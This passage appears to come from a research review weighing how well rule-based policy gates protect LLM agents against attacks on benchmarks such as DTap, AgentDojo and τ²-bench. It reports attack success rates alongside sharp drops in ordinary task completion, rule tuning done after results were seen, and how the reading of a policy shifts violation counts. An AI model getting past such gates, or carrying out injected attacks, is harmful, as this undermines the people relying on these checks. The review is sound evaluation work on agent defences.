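A low attack success rate means little unless the agent can still do its job. Sankar and colleagues tested agents under a read-only policy on DTap, a benchmark of attacks. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because most of those tasks required writing something. In telecom, where tasks rarely required writing, agents continued to complete about 75 per cent. Yu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a single rule that had never fired. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, correcting the rule reduced executed attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

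Researchers also choose which rules to test. Sankar and colleagues encoded only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. AgentDojo comes with no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own policies and revised the banking one after it interfered with ordinary tasks. *Soteria* (2026), which tests another rule-based system on τ²-bench, reports that its developers corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Any company would make such repairs, but scores measured after them are likely to be higher than a first draft of the rules would get on new tasks.

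The checks reduced violations in Yu and colleagues' test, but the size of the reduction depends on how the airline policy is interpreted. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3 per cent of the unprotected agent's changes broke the encoded rules. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8 per cent. With the checks on, it was 2.6 per cent under both readings.

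Small differences between runs may be noise. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports ten trials that passed without the gate and failed with it. In six of them the gate had refused nothing, so a refusal could not have caused the failure.

No outside team appears to have published a rerun of Reddy and colleagues' four gates. The later airline results come from other gates run on the same 50 tasks. The tests of Progent by Yu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues come closest to independent checks, but both teams were promoting a competing system. All of these agents worked in simulated companies, where a false block lowers a benchmark score but loses no real customers.
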